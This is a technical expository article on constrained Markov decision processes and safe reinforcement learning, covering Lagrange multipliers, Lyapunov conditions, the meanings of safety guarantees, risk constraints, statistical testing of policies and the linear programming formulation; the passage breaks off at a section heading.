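# Constrained Markov decision processes and Lyapunov methods for safe reinforcement learning: what the multipliers and guarantees certify

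## Markov decision processes, safety costs and Lagrange multipliers

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a machine that has a job to do and a limit on how much harm it may cause while doing it. Its main use today is in reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to favor those that bring the most reward. Some of the actions it tries will be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks for studying this problem, was introduced with the example of a factory arm that flails at random early in training while people work nearby. In the constrained model, the designer measures harm separately from reward and sets a limit on it.

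The obvious alternative to a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable behaviour. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue more generally, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that nobody can work out which penalty will produce a desired level of safety before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that a penalty that works by the end of training doesn't ensure safe behaviour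 during training. Constraints alone don't ensure it either, since, as Ray and colleagues concede, the constrained model supplies no method for staying within the limit during exploration.

Critics also object that somebody still has to specify what counts as harm. An agent can stay within its limit and still do damage that the designer forgot to count. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn the measure of harm from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They conjecture that this measure will carry over better from task to task, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is assembling. This is a reasonable hope, but it does not answer the objection, because every guarantee about a constrained agent covers only the harm that the designer chose to measure.

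### The model and the constrained problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes decisions that an agent makes one step at a time. At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode. Reinforcement learning deals mostly with the case where the agent does not know P and has to learn from experience.

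The return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E stands for the average over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away gets about 35% of its full weight. For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, the designer can set γ to 1 to give every reward full weight.

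A constrained MDP adds a second signal, the safety cost c(s, a). It might be 1 for every step in which a robot touches a person and 0 otherwise. Adding up costs in the same way as rewards gives the expected cost J_c(π), and the designer chooses a limit d for it. A policy is feasible if J_c(π) ≤ d. The whole problem then fits on one line:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

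Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give this as the standard formulation, with one such inequality for each kind of harm. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also list alternatives to limiting the discounted sum, such as limits on the average cost per step and on the probability of a high total cost.

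Limiting a total is often the right choice. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, mention a drone that can safely use a lot of power in a short burst as long as its battery doesn't run out. A cap on consumption at every step would forbid such bursts. The designer does need a limit at every step for other hazards, such as a torque that breaks a joint the first time a motor exceeds it.

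### The delivery robot

For example, each morning a delivery robot takes one of two routes or stays at home. The cost might be the number of near-collisions with pedestrians, and the limit on expected cost is 2 per day.

| Choice | Reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 4 |
| Slow route | 6 | 1 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |

Taking the fast route every day exceeds the limit. Taking the slow route every day earns 6, the most any fixed choice can earn within the limit, and leaves one unit of permitted cost unused. Replacing a slow morning with a fast one adds 4 to the reward and 3 to the cost, so the operator gains by having the robot choose at random each morning, taking the fast route with probability one third. This is the highest probability the limit allows, and it gives an average reward of 7⅓.

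A fixed rota of two slow days and one fast day would earn the same on average, but everyone would know which morning has an expected cost of 4. Under the lottery, the expected cost is 2 every morning until the draw.

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each state, and the same policy is optimal wherever the agent starts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, uses a two-position machine to show that a constraint can remove both properties. On the left, the machine can stay, for no reward or cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. On the right, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Only the first step counts, and the expected cost must not exceed 0. Suppose the machine starts on the left with probability ¾. Always moving has an expected cost of ½, which is over the limit, and never moving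 has an expected reward of only ¼. Moving with probability ⅓ meets the limit exactly and raises the expected reward to ½. The best probability changes with the starting odds. One limit is enough to require a randomised policy here, as with the delivery robot, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect such policies with problems that have several limits.

Randomising has a practical drawback that the mathematics leaves out. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that a car or website whose behaviour depends on chance is hard to defend, because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. An operator who rules out randomised policies has to accept the lower reward, which is 6 for the delivery robot.

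### A price on cost

The usual way to handle the limit is to turn it into a price. A Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that is zero or positive, is the charge per unit of safety cost, and the Lagrangian combines it with the return:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) + λ(d − J_c(π))

L adds to a policy's return when its cost is below the limit and subtracts from it when the cost is above, in proportion to the difference. For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for all policies, so maximising L amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with reward r(s, a) − λc(s, a). Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to solve it, which largely explains the method's popularity. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret a high multiplier at the optimum as a sign that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost.

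With a multiplier of 1, the delivery robot's fast route is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the slow one 6 − 1 = 5, so the robot goes fast every day and breaks the limit. With a multiplier of 2, the routes are worth 2 and 4, so it goes slow every day. The routes tie at some multiplier between 1 and 2. Every mixture of them then has the same value, including the infeasible policy of always going fast, so an algorithm that chooses a policy using only the correct multiplier may still return an unsafe one.

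*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares choosing a policy under a fixed multiplier with playing rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays the three moves with equal probability, every strategy does equally well on average, but only the equal-probability strategy cannot be exploited if the opponent can change. Similarly, a constrained problem requires a policy that still performs well when the multiplier can change. A fixed multiplier therefore cannot replace the constraint, even at its optimal value.

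### A check at every step

A limit on a total is hard for an agent to apply in the middle of an episode, because most of the total is still to come. Lyapunov functions, which control engineers have long used to prove that systems are stable, can replace the single condition on the total with many smaller ones.

A driver has 50 euros for road tolls. She writes an amount beside every town on her map, meant to cover the tolls from there to her destination, with at most 50 at the start and 0 at the end. She takes a road only if its toll plus the amount at the next town is no more than the amount at her current town. Each check involves only two neighbouring towns. When she adds up these inequalities along the route, the amounts in between cancel, so the total toll is no more than the amount at the start. The amounts are a Lyapunov function. If the next town is random, the same check on averages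 limits the expected total, which is the quantity a constrained MDP restricts.

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) applied the idea to learning agents, though with a different aim from limiting a cost. They describe a Lyapunov function as a kind of energy that a system keeps losing, like the motion of a ball rolling to a halt. They propose offering the agent only actions that lower this energy. If every available action lowers it by at least Δ until the system reaches a target region, then a system starting with energy L arrives within L/Δ steps, rounded up. This holds however the agent chooses among those actions, even if it is learning, exploring or choosing at random. This strong guarantee requires a person to find a suitable function first. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that this may not be easy, and that restricting the actions can exclude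 behaviour that is both safe and better.

### From operations research to robots

Constrained MDPs were studied before they were used in machine learning. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) traces the linear programming solution to Kallenberg in 1983 and the Lagrange multiplier solution to Ross and to Beutler and Ross in 1985. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs became the standard reference for the basic theorems, including the need for randomised policies. This early work mostly assumed that the transition probabilities were known and that the states were few enough to list.

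Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to handle camera images and other inputs too varied to list, removed both assumptions, so many of the proofs that relied on them no longer applied. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm from 2017, trained neural networks under cost limits. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) joined the two lines of work in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* by using Lyapunov functions to enforce the limit of a constrained MDP. They construct the function from a baseline policy, one already known to be feasible, so nobody has to devise it by hand.

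Researchers have since applied constrained MDPs to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes SafeVLA, a method that trains them as a constrained MDP with a separate budget for each safety cost. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that this sort of Lagrangian training often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its alternative estimates the region where the robot can still stay safe and switches to recovery near the edge of that region. Over five benchmarks, this method cut cumulative safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, and the robots completed more tasks.

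### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers in this field call their agents safe in at least three very different senses. Suppose training runs for K episodes and the agent uses policy πₖ in episode k.

Safety on average over training requires only that the average of J_c(π₁), …, J_c(π_K) be at most d. A delivery robot that alternates between the fast route and staying home meets this requirement when d is 2, because its costs of 4 and 0 average to 2, although on half of the days it uses a policy with twice the permitted cost. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) criticises earlier primal-dual methods, which alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier, because they guarantee safety only for the average policy and can be unsafe in, for example, half the episodes. Its own algorithm can still exceed the limit in some episodes, but for any fixed tolerance, the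 share of episodes that exceed the limit by more than that tolerance shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

Safety at every training iteration requires J_c(π_k) ≤ d for each policy the agent uses, including the first. The robot that draws lots every morning meets this requirement. Chow and colleagues aim for this standard and criticize the Lagrangian method because its policies become safe only in the limit of long training. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the standard holds with high probability for a class of large problems, provided that the agent starts with a policy known to be feasible with some margin. Such an assumption seems hard to avoid, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment may break the limit with the first policy it tries. Kitamura and colleagues call the property "episode-wise" safety, but the inequality restricts only the expected cost of the policy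 in each episode. The cost that actually occurs may be higher, although the name could easily suggest otherwise.

Requiring safety in every episode limits that actual cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the condition as a total cost that stays within the limit with probability 1. If the delivery robot's costs are always exactly 4 and 1, the lottery exceeds the limit every morning it picks the fast route, and the best remaining choice is the slow route, with a reward of 6. If the slow route is usually free of incidents but has a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident costing 100, its expected cost is still 1, but staying home is the only choice that meets the condition. The expected costs are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine which policies are safe in this sense.

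Under the stricter condition, a policy may also need a record of past damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two actions. Going left brings reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If the agent may suffer at most three units of damage, the best plan is to go left three times and then right. A policy based only on the current state cannot do this, because that state does not record how many times the agent has gone left. The paper therefore adds the remaining damage budget to the state. An action is then allowed only if the remaining budget covers the worst damage that could still follow, assuming the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards.

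*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, discusses a condition that falls between a limit on expected cost and certain safety. The robot must stay inside a set of safe states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. A limit on expected cost can enforce this. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 to every step outside the set and limits the expected undiscounted total to δ, the probability of ever leaving is at most δ, because it cannot exceed the expected number of steps outside. However, a robot can satisfy the condition and still exceed the cost limit. If it leaves the set in 1% of runs and then stays outside for 50 steps, it satisfies the condition with δ = 0.01, but its expected cost is 0.5, fifty times the limit.

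## Stating a safety requirement as a limit and testing it

To turn "the robot should rarely hit anyone" into a constraint, the designer has to choose a cost, a period over which to add it up, a limit, and a rule for dealing with chance. Each choice changes which policies are feasible.

### Cost, period and limit

The simplest cost is a count of violations. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, test agents on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In its running tasks, the cost is 1 for every step on which the robot exceeds a speed threshold, so a robot slightly over the threshold incurs the same cost as one going twice as fast. The alternative is to measure severity, as Lu and Yi (2026) do for overloaded power lines in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*. A severity scale is harder to write down because someone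 has to decide how much worse one harm is than another.

Costs can also be negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) describes a car whose cost is the fuel it burns, whose limit is the size of its tank, and whose refuelling stops count as negative costs. Negative costs work for fuel but would be a mistake for injuries, because an agent could then offset a collision with beneficial actions.

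A limit needs to specify the period it covers. The Safety-Gymnasium tasks last up to 1,000 steps and have a limit of 25, so a robot may speed on 2.5% of the steps in a full episode. Over 100 steps, the same limit would allow speeding on 25% of the steps. Choosing a limit is easier if the operator starts from the harm people would accept over a period they can picture. For example, an operator who accepts one minor collision per robot in a year of 250 working days needs a daily limit of 0.004 collisions per robot. If even the most careful policy exceeds that limit, no policy is feasible, and the operator has to change the task or the limit. Some limits also change over time, such as the speed limit along a road.

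### What an expected total permits

An average can hide a disaster, as the slow route with its rare accident showed. A robot that completes 99 episodes at a cost of 0 and one at a cost of 100 averages 1 per episode, the same as a robot that scrapes a wall once in every episode at a cost of 1.

Markov's inequality gives the most that an average can reveal about bad episodes. If the total cost C is never negative, then for any positive amount x:

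P(C ≥ x) ≤ E[C] / x

If a share p of episodes cost at least x, those episodes alone contribute at least px to the average. With an average of 1, at most 1% of episodes can cost 100 or more. The first robot reaches that maximum, so the average alone can't support a tighter bound. For costs near the limit, the bound rules out very little. A policy that costs 25.2 in 99% of episodes and nothing in the rest has an average of 24.95, so it satisfies an average limit of 25 while exceeding 25 in nearly every episode.

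A designer can still control rare events by setting a much lower limit on the average cost. By Markov's inequality, an average of at most 0.25 keeps the probability of a cost of 25 or more to at most 1%. Lu and Yi tested this substitution on a simulated battery in a small power grid, where the probability of excessive overload could be at most 15%. The best policy under the probability limit earned 4.464, and the best mixture of policies under the substitute limit earned 4.455, only 0.2% less. But certifying a policy under the substitute limit took much more data. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, their method for the probability limit found a policy it could certify in 59 of 60 trials. The method that used the average found none at any tested sample size up to 10,000.

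### Late harms

Most training algorithms discount costs as well as rewards. At γ = 0.99, a harm 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size, and a harm 500 steps away for 0.7%. An injury with a cost of 100 at step 500 therefore adds only 0.66 to the discounted total. Lu and Yi give a formula for the step after which all remaining costs add no more than a chosen amount. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, a policy could do the greatest possible harm at every step after step 691 and add at most 0.1 to the total that is compared with its limit.

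Discounted and undiscounted limits are also on different scales. At γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 100, so a discounted limit of 25 lets an agent incur a cost of 1 on a quarter of all steps, or 250 times in 1,000 steps. Tetteh and Fleming note that the programs they tested learn from discounted costs but are tested on undiscounted ones. Copying the undiscounted limit of 25 into a discounted constraint would permit about ten times the intended cost.

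Discounting also weakens the link between expected cost and the probability of an accident. If every unsafe step costs 1, a violation during the first 50 steps adds at least 0.61 to the discounted total. A limit of 0.01 on the expected total then keeps the probability of such a violation below 1.7%. A violation at step 1,000 adds only about 0.00004, so the same limit gives no useful bound on its probability. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) therefore restricts its argument for this kind of guarantee to discount factors close to 1 and short enough horizons.

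For a machine that runs indefinitely, the designer can instead limit the long-run average, which gives every step the same weight:

lim (1/T) E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}] as T grows without bound

A long-run average counts late harms in full but leaves out any harm that eventually stops. A robot that injures someone on its first day and nobody afterwards has an average of zero. According to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the average often suits the task better than a discounted total, and algorithms designed for discounted constraints often do badly when the constraint is an average. Moving γ towards 1 does not solve this problem in theory. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) points out that the bounds in standard guarantees for discounted problems grow with powers of 1/(1 − γ), so they become useless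 as γ approaches 1.

### Limits on probability

A probability limit, or chance constraint, can require either that the total cost C exceed d with probability at most δ, written P(C > d) ≤ δ, or that the probability of entering any unsafe state during the episode be at most δ. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) argue for the second. They object that a limit on expected cost may allow a violation in every run, when even one collision is too many for a self-driving car.

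As the previous section showed, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ is enough to keep the probability of any violation at or below δ. Chen and colleagues work out how much reward can be lost by using this limit in place of the probability limit. An episode of N steps contains at most N unsafe ones, so a policy that meets the probability limit has at most δN unsafe steps on average. The probability limit is therefore no stricter than limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, and no looser than limiting it to δN. For δ = 1% and N = 1,000, those limits are 0.01 and 10.

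Let λ be the optimal multiplier for the tight limit, in units of reward per expected unsafe step. The substitute loses at most λδ(N − 1) in return if the agent's policies can represent any behaviour. If λ is 0.1, the loss is at most about 1. When safety requires giving up a lot of reward, λ is large and the bound is not very informative. The two problems are the same when δ = 0.

Training methods adjust a policy along a gradient, the direction that improves it fastest. Chen and colleagues suggest that designers mostly use expected costs because there was no ready formula for the gradient of a violation probability until Chen and colleagues supplied one in earlier work.

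A probability limit ignores the size of a violation. If up to 1% of episodes may have a cost above 25, a policy can meet the limit whether the cost in those episodes is 26 or 26,000.

### Limits on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes the size of the cost into account. CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. For the robot with one disaster in 100 episodes, CVaR is 10 at the 10% level and 100 at the 1% level, so the choice of α matters. Requiring CVaR to be at most d is stricter than requiring P(C > d) ≤ α, because if a share α of episodes cost more than d, their average would also be more than d. A policy with rare extreme episodes can still meet the CVaR limit if the other episodes in the worst share α keep the average at or below d.

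Tetteh and Fleming measured CVaR at the 10% level for standard algorithms that constrain expected cost. On one navigation task, Constrained Policy Optimization had an average cost of 19, under the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. On another, their own algorithm averaged 20 overall and 204 in the worst tenth. When costs can't be negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean, so almost all of the cost on the second task came from those episodes, which the overall average doesn't show.

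Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the first task, including some that adjusted the multiplier using the ten most recent training episodes. None of the policies brought CVaR down to 25. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. On simulated running tasks, several methods met the same limit and kept a good reward. They suggest that CVaR can be controlled when safe, rewarding episodes are common. This is plausible, but because at least one method met the CVaR limit on every running task and none did on any navigation task, some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

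Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply CVaR to individual steps instead of whole episodes. Their method rests on a formula that turns an average over the worst cases into an ordinary average. Written for the cost X of one step, it is:

CVaR_α(X) = min over t of { t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / α }

The best t separates the worst share α of outcomes from the rest. Once t is fixed, the expression in braces is an ordinary expected cost in which the part of X above t is multiplied by 1/α. The agent can then use any standard algorithm for a constrained MDP while an outer loop adjusts t. Lee and colleagues prove that using multipliers for these constraints introduces no error if, for every t in a region around the best one, some policy meets the limits with room to spare. They say that earlier methods based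 on the CVaR of whole episodes had no comparable result. The framework also covers the wider family of risk measures named in the title, which replace the factor 1/α with other weightings of bad outcomes.

Measuring cost per step instead of per episode also changes what "worst" means. Suppose two robots each run 100 episodes of 100 steps. The first incurs a cost of 1 on every step of one episode and none in the others, while the second incurs a cost of 1 on exactly one step of every episode. Without discounting, both incur a cost on 1% of steps, so their per-step CVaR is the same at every level. Only a measure of whole episodes shows that the first robot had one very bad episode, with a total cost of 100.

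### Limits that always hold

For some hazards, limiting the average cost is not enough. The strictest form of constraint requires c(s, a) ≤ d at every step with probability 1. Kushwaha and colleagues list examples such as the altitude of a drone, the voltage in a power grid and the pressure in a chemical plant. A per-step limit rules out any single dangerous moment, but many small harms can still add up, just as a drug dose that is acceptable every day may be poisonous over a month.

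McMahan and Zhu require the accumulated cost to stay within the limit at every moment. Checking a car's fuel total only at the end of a trip is not enough, for example, because the car can't drive on fuel that it will buy later. They prove that policies designed for expected-cost or probability limits can exceed such a limit by any amount. As with the damage budget in the previous section, a good policy has to depend on the cost accumulated so far. Randomising doesn't help, because for every randomised policy there is a deterministic one that is just as safe and gets at least as much reward.

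When a cost limit must hold on every run, a small change in the limit can cause a large change in the best achievable reward. Suppose the delivery robot's fast route always costs exactly 4 and its slow route exactly 1. Lowering the limit from 4 to 3.99 rules out the fast route and cuts the best reward from 10 to 6. Under a limit on expected cost, the robot would take the fast route slightly less often and lose about 0.01 in expected reward.

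| Limit on | Condition | What it still permits | Computation when the environment is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[C] ≤ d | Rare disasters | Linear program |
| Long-run average | Average cost per step ≤ d | Any harm that eventually stops | Linear program in standard cases |
| Probability | P(C > d) ≤ δ | Violations of any size, if rare | NP-hard; fast if a small excess is acceptable |
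| Worst cases | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | Extremes rare enough to be diluted | Specialised methods |
| Running total | Total so far ≤ d, always | Harm up to d in every episode | NP-hard; fast if a small excess is acceptable |
| Every step | c(s, a) ≤ d, always | Many small harms | Remove unsafe actions, then solve an ordinary MDP |

The expected total is popular in large part because it leads to a linear program (last column), a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. "NP-hard" means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. McMahan and Zhu show the difficulty by turning a classic packing puzzle into a constrained MDP. At each step the agent decides whether to put an item in a bag. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the bag's strength is the limit. An agent that could always find the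 best policy could solve every such puzzle.

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gets around this by letting the policy exceed its limits by a small amount ε. An algorithm can then match the best feasible reward in polynomial time, as long as the number of constraints is fixed. For a probability limit, the allowance applies to both the cost threshold and the probability of exceeding it. A designer who can't accept any excess could lower the limit by ε beforehand, but as the delivery robot example shows, a slightly lower limit can mean a much lower reward.

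*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that ready-made software packages mostly support limits on the expected total and limits that the total must stay within with probability 1. Unless someone writes new code, the designer may have to choose between these two.

### How many episodes to test

A test measures the average cost over a finite number of episodes, and a dangerous policy may be lucky. Hoeffding's inequality allows for luck without assuming anything about how the costs are distributed within a known range. If every episode costs between 0 and M, then after n independent episodes, with 95% confidence:

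true mean ≤ measured mean + M √(ln 20 / 2n)

With costs between 0 and 10, a margin of 0.5 takes about 600 episodes. If the limit is 2, a policy then passes when its measured average cost is 1.5 or less. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes, about 2,400.

The range of possible costs matters just as much. An episode of a running task in Safety-Gymnasium can have a total cost of up to 1,000, so the 100 test episodes that Tetteh and Fleming used for each policy give a margin of 122, nearly five times the limit. Other inequalities use the measured spread of the costs and need fewer episodes when the spread is small. They require care when disasters are rare, because a test that misses the disasters also underestimates the spread. The robot with a 1% chance of disaster per episode has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without one, in which case its measured average and spread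 are both zero.

Catastrophes are better counted directly. If episodes are independent and each has probability p of a catastrophe, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, so 3,000 clean episodes support the claim that the rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A single catastrophe in that test raises the bound to about 0.16%. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high, since a fleet that runs 10,000 episodes a day would have ten catastrophes a day on average. Supporting a claim of less than one in a million takes about three million clean episodes.

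Lu and Yi build a test of this kind into their training algorithm for probability limits. After training, the algorithm runs the policy on fresh episodes and accepts it only if the measured violation rate is below the allowed rate by a set margin. With one constraint, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 18,400 episodes. If the policy fails the test, the algorithm reports the question as unresolved, which is less misleading than returning the safest policy it could find.

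Estimating CVaR takes more data than estimating the mean, because only the worst episodes carry information about it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the effective sample size as αn for n episodes, so 100 test episodes at the 10% level provide an effective sample of ten.

All these calculations assume that the tester fixes the number of episodes in advance, draws them from the conditions the agent will meet in use, and tests the policy the operator will deploy. Tetteh and Fleming switched off the randomness in each trained policy and tested its average action, so their results apply only to a robot that also runs without randomness. If the delivery robot always took its most likely route, it would go slow every day, and a test of that version would include none of the mornings when the lottery picks the fast route. A test of one policy also does not certify the training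 method. On one running task, Tetteh and Fleming trained the same algorithm five times and got four policies within the CVaR limit and one above it.

### Choosing the checkpoint that passed

Training produces a series of saved policies, called checkpoints. Testing them all and deploying one that passes invalidates the calculation. A policy with a true catastrophe rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a catastrophe. If 20 checkpoints all have that rate and each is tested on its own 3,000 episodes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

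*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a study of a compressed robot-control model, shows how large the difference can be. The checkpoint that scored best on the scenes used for selection completed 24 of 36 tasks on those scenes and 18 of 36 on new ones. The drop could be due to luck in selection, but also to the training data, which came from the selection scenes. Two neighbouring checkpoints completed 20 and 21 tasks on the new scenes, but the researchers had already fixed their choice and reported 18. Switching to the checkpoint that completed 21 would have repeated the mistake of selecting a checkpoint and reporting its score on the same scenes.

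*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to estimate the bias by splitting the test items in half, choosing a checkpoint using one half, and scoring it on both. The estimate is the difference between the checkpoint's apparent gains on the two halves.

The remedy that needs the fewest episodes is to choose a checkpoint with one set of episodes and test only that checkpoint on a fresh set. Alternatively, the tester can test all 20 checkpoints and divide the 5% risk of error among them. Each checkpoint then needs about 6,000 episodes without a violation, or 120,000 in total, compared with 3,000 for one fresh test. If the chosen checkpoint fails, trying the next one counts as another attempt.

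### When the cost is measured badly

Running more episodes cannot correct a faulty cost signal. Suppose the delivery robot's sensor misses half of all near-collisions. The fast route then has a measured cost of 2 a day and a true cost of 4. The training algorithm will choose it every day because it appears to meet the limit exactly, and a longer test with the same sensor will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Training can also make the error worse. If the sensor works badly in the dark, dark streets will have a misleadingly low measured cost, and the agent will learn to prefer them.

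Learning algorithms can also make this sort of mistake with a perfect sensor, because they have to estimate future costs from limited experience. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of violations during training. Its method raises the estimates in regions where costs have been high, with a correction to keep the agent from becoming too cautious. This helps with prediction errors but not with collisions that the sensor never recorded.

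To find collisions that the recorded cost missed, the tester needs a second source of information, such as people who watch video of randomly chosen episodes. Episodes with a recorded cost of zero deserve particular attention. If reviewers check 300 of these, chosen at random, and find no collisions, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of zero-cost episodes contain a collision that a reviewer would notice.

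## Solving the problem when the environment is known

When the designer knows the transition probabilities and can list every state and action, a computer can calculate the best feasible policy before the agent acts, so the agent has nothing to learn. The computer solves for how often the agent takes each action in each state, because the problem is much simpler in those terms.

### Counting visits

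The return need not be a concave function of a policy's action probabilities, and a search that makes small improvements can get stuck far from the best policy. Suppose a robot at the entrance to a corridor can either wait outside, which ends the run, or go in. Inside, it can deliver a parcel for a reward of 1 or turn back for nothing. One policy always enters and delivers, so its return is 1. Another always waits, and would turn back if it were inside, so its return is 0. A policy that averages their action probabilities enters half the time and delivers on half of those occasions, so its return is ¼. If the return were concave, it would be at least ½, the average of the two returns.

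Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin once and follows one of the two policies for the whole run. Its expected return is ½, the average of the expected returns of the two policies. The expected number of times it enters, waits, delivers or turns back is also the average of the numbers for the two policies. If the coin is biased, these averages are weighted by the probability of choosing each policy.

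The occupancy measure records these visits with discounting:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, so ρ(s, a) is the share of discounted time the agent spends taking action a in state s. The return and the expected cost are weighted sums of the entries:

J_r(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)
J_c(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

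For tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, expected visit counts do the same job.

Not every table of numbers describes a possible policy. The robot cannot deliver in the corridor more often than it enters. In general, the time spent in a state has to match the arrivals there:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′ that could lead to s. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this equation as conservation of flow. A table of nonnegative numbers that satisfies it in every state is the occupancy measure of some policy, and the designer can read that policy off the table:

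π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′

For the robot that tosses a coin, this gives a policy that enters with probability ½ and always delivers once inside. It earns the same ½ without remembering the result of the toss. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that this works for any policy, even one that uses the whole history of the run, so an agent with a limit on its expected discounted cost gains nothing from memory.

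### The linear program

The constrained problem becomes:

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ) over all ρ ≥ 0
subject to flow balance in every state
and Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

The objective and constraints are linear in ρ, so this is a linear program. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 unknowns and 1,000 balance equations, and each kind of harm adds one inequality.

The delivery robot makes one decision a day, so the unknowns are the probabilities of its three choices:

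maximise 10x_fast + 6x_slow
subject to x_fast + x_slow + x_home = 1 and 4x_fast + x_slow ≤ 2, with no x below zero

If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the region the constraints allow. Here that region has four corners. Staying home every day earns 0, and going slow every day earns 6. Going fast half the time and staying home otherwise earns 5. The best corner is the lottery from the first section, going fast with probability ⅓ and slow with probability ⅔, which earns 7⅓.

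Corners also show how much randomness a robot needs. Without a cost limit, the corners correspond to deterministic policies, and all other occupancy measures are mixtures of the corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the mixture result for long-run averages. With n states and M limits, a corner has at most n + M entries above zero. Each state the robot visits needs at least one of these entries, which leaves at most M for extra actions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the same bound for a much wider class of problems. With one limit, a robot with a thousand states needs to randomise in at most one of them, between two actions, so an operator has at most one random choice to justify.

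The linear program requires rewards and costs to have the same discount factor, since a different factor produces a different occupancy measure. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Eugene Feinberg's theorem that checking feasibility is NP-hard for problems with m states and 2m − 1 limits, each with a different discount factor.

### Starting somewhere else

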